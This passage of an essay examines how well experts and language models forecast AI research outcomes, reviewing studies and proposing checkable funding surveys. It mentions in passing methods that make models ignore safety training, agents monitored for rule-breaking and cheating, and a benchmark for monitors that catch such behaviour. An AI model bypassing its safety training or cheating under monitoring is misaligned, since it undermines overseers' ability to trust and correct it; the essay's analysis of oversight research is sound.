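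This supports asking specialists, but an AI survey has less protection against their bias. On an NIH panel, a reviewer close to an applicant sits with others who aren't. In the O'Brien survey, an area's raters may all have been close to it, and researchers in some fields may be more enthusiastic about their own area than those in others. A modest fix would be to have a few researchers from neighbouring fields rate each area as well, and to publish their averages separately.

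### AI ideas before and after the experiment

The grant studies use citations from decades of medicine. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is a much closer test, using ideas for improving language models' results by changing their instructions. Some ideas came from researchers and others from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and experts had already scored them. The team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from a topic that researcher had chosen. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

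| Average score out of 10 | 19 human ideas, before | After | 24 AI ideas, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas at first but lower at the end. There is strong evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more, but the human ideas' final lead wasn't statistically significant when each idea counted once.

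A funder would care more about whether the ideas that looked best within each group turned out best, and there is little sign that they did. The correlation between initial and final overall scores was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement about AI ideas, it was −0.32. With only 19 human ideas, the true correlation for that group could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so experts may have had some foresight that the study was too small to detect. The final scores were also opinions, and noise in them would make any real correlation look weaker.

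Reviewers' comments help to explain the drop. Before the experiments, many reviewers judged the idea on the assumption that it would work. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" but thought a successful version would deserve publication anywhere. Afterwards, nearly all reviewers looked at the results, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that they had overlooked when judging the idea alone. In six AI projects, the researchers had also replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those projects didn't change the conclusions.

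This suggests an advantage of asking about importance and tractability separately, as the O'Brien questionnaire does, because respondents who are excited by an idea at least have to consider whether it will work.

### Choosing between two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested predictions against measured results instead of reviews. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of making a model ignore its safety training, and asked which had scored better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs on topics they knew, with five people judging each pair.

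| Who predicted | Correct, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 (48.9%) |
| Best expert in each topic, picked afterwards | 27 (60.0%) |
| Language model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a search tool | 29 (64.4%) |

The experts did no better than chance. With so few pairs, their true success rate could still be about 60%, so the result rules out great foresight but leaves room for a little. They spent only nine minutes on each judgement, though most survey respondents spend less than that on a research area.

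The experts barely agreed with one another. Each sided with the majority 75% of the time, but five people flipping coins would side with their own majority about 69% of the time, because each of them is part of it. A vote can't extract much knowledge from answers that are close to random.

The trained model scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, while ordinary models at the time did no better than guessing. Past results therefore contain patterns that can predict new ones, even if experts miss them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1% from a much smaller model trained on public leaderboards.

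Newer models need no special training to do fairly well. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs and asked five leading models to predict the effect of each. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained 49% of the variation in the effects (R² = 0.49). The task was easier than a funder's in one respect, because the team had requested that half the changes make the program worse.

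The paper also converts R² into a measure more useful to funders. If results follow a bell curve, picking the top-ranked idea brings, on average, √R² of the gain over an average idea that picking the best one would have brought. That is 70% for Opus 5.5 (R² = 0.49) and would be 10% for NIH scores of 20 or better (R² of about 0.01). The NIH figure is only a rough guide because citations are much more lopsided than a bell curve, but it shows how little a funder may gain by following the order within a group of good proposals.

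Neither Bansal and colleagues nor *rTaste* (2026) had human forecasters for comparison. In *rTaste*, six models proposed small experiments and forecast whether each would pass a threshold. The models' own reading and searching didn't measurably improve the forecasts.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 experts, including some who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on eight problems such as choosing training data for a language model. The expert or the model under test decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI system always wrote the code, so coding skill didn't count. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results with less than half the computing time (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

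Some people and models are clearly better than others at choosing the next experiment. But participants in TasteVal saw the result of one experiment before choosing another, and they had a score to maximise. People who rank research areas have neither that feedback nor a score. The tests of single ideas are mainly relevant to judging tractability, where AI forecasts might already be a useful check on experts' ratings. These tests provide very little evidence about whether anyone can judge importance.

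### Skill at research and skill at strategy

The importance of a research area depends on politics, economics and power as well as on how AI systems work. To judge whether solving a problem would prevent disasters, a respondent has to guess which dangers will come first, whether companies will use the solution and how governments will react. A good researcher has learned from hundreds of failed experiments, but may never have had clear feedback on guesses like these.

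The argument is that a funder can learn little about someone's strategic judgement from a strong research record. It doesn't imply that researchers are worse at strategy than other people. They can use technical knowledge to rule out plans that can't work, and some kinds of research probably train habits that carry over, such as reasoning carefully from weak evidence. But surveys like the O'Brien one tend to choose respondents by research record, which is a good way to find people who can judge whether $10 million would bring progress. It is less clear that the same people can judge what would prevent a catastrophe.

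Deciding who should answer instead is much harder. A strong forecasting record is the most objective sign, but it usually comes from questions that resolve within a year or two. Political influence is another possible sign, though many influential people have made terrible decisions. Some people point to those who noticed a major problem years before others did, but that is a very short forecasting record and can easily mislead. If 100 people guessed at five events that were each as likely as not, about three would get all five right by luck.

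A proper test needs many more questions. To pass four out of five people who are right 60% of the time, but only one in 20 of those who are guessing, a test would need about 150 yes-or-no questions with independent answers. A team could get that many from AI experiments in a few months. It might take decades to get as many from major strategic questions about AI, by which time the people who passed would have retired.

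### What became of the lists from 2021 and 2025

Some topics that did well in the 2025 survey were prominent by late 2026. Monitoring AI agents, which ranked fourth, had become part of ordinary research practice. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, let agents work for up to 120 hours, used two AI monitors to check the agents' messages to one another, and had a third system look for cheating after each run. Tests for cyberattack abilities, which ranked fifth, were among the priorities in the Singapore consensus text of July 2026.

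The clearest omission was tests of how well AI can do AI research, which had too few ratings to be ranked. By October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn could cite safety policies from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that treat this ability as important to track, and reports that AI was doing much of the research inside leading labs. The omission resulted more from the minimum number of ratings required than from the experts' judgment, since they never gave the topic a low score.

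The technology has also changed since the survey closed, when models that reason at length were still new. All five models that Bansal and colleagues tested in 2026 let the user choose how much reasoning to do, and for Opus 5.5 the highest setting raised R² from 0.35 to 0.49. Someone who rated the oversight of language models in early 2025 was partly rating a different kind of system, and had to judge whether its written reasoning would be worth monitoring.

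The items on the 2021 forum list have held up better than their ranking. Timelines came 15th and the speed of the transition 16th, but by 2026 researchers were building experiments to measure what drives both. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The change also raised, from 51% to 88%, the model's estimate of the chance that improvements in AI's research judgement alone could keep accelerating progress. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that the recent trend will continue.

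Public access to AI ranked last in the 2021 poll. The models in the 2026 prediction study came from four companies, and anyone can download the weights of two of the models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. So far, then, control is spread among several companies and access is wide, but the poll was about transformative AI, and that could still turn out differently. The top-ranked variable, the alignment tax, is hard to check because the poll didn't include a way to measure it.

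### Prominent topics and good investments

Even a list that correctly predicted every research topic of 2026 could have been bad advice for a funder in 2025. The funder needed to know what an extra $10 million would change. That depends on what would have happened without the money, which nobody can observe for a single research area.

AI companies had their own reasons to pay for tests for dangerous capabilities, including pressure from governments and customers. If they would have spent $200 million anyway, a charity's $10 million may have brought the results forward by a few weeks. The same sum might have doubled the work on a topic that nobody discusses today, perhaps because nobody funded it.

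Prominence can mislead in other ways. A ranking can make its top items prominent by drawing money and newcomers to them. If an early grant solves a problem, the topic can disappear, so the best investment of 2025 could look like a wrong guess in 2026. When a topic is still on every list two years later, the experts may have been right that it was important but far too hopeful about how tractable it was.

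### Building a survey that someone can check

The O'Brien survey's answers on tractability are almost checkable. The survey asked which indicators would best measure progress in each area, and its tractability question covered a two-year period, which ends between December 2026 and March 2027 depending on when each person answered. But that question asked about "significant, measurable advancements" without naming a measure, and it assumed an extra $10 million that many areas probably never received.

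A better version would turn the most useful indicators into forecasts. For agent monitoring, the organisers might specify a fixed collection of agent runs and ask whether, by a given date, any published monitor will catch 90% of the rule-breaking with false alarms in fewer than 1% of honest runs. Respondents would give one probability assuming the extra money and another without it. After the deadline, the organisers would score whichever forecast applied with

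(probability − result)²

where the result is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The organisers would need to keep a confidential record of who said what and which fields they work in. They could then see whether specialists were more accurate than their neighbours or merely more hopeful, and whether either group beat a language model or a simple rule such as assuming that every area progresses at its past rate.

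This would show whether the forecasts were accurate, but not whether the funding changed the outcome. To test that, a funder could choose partly by lottery. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers pick out the best 20% of proposals and that the agency then draw lots among them. They note that New Zealand's Health Research Council had already used a lottery for one type of grant. When scores can't separate good proposals, a lottery chooses about as well as the scores would, and it creates a fair comparison between funded and unfunded work.

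If funding raised the chance of reaching an indicator from 45% to 60%, a funder would need about 170 funded and 170 unfunded projects to have a good chance of detecting the increase. No list of research areas is that long, so several funders would have to pool individual projects over a few years and follow the unfunded ones too.

Importance will remain the hardest part to check, because the outcome that matters is a disaster that may never happen. Organisers can make a limited check by asking respondents to forecast whether a result will be used, for example whether at least two leading AI companies will adopt a monitoring method within three years of its publication. Adoption doesn't prove that a method prevents harm, but a method no company uses is unlikely to prevent much.
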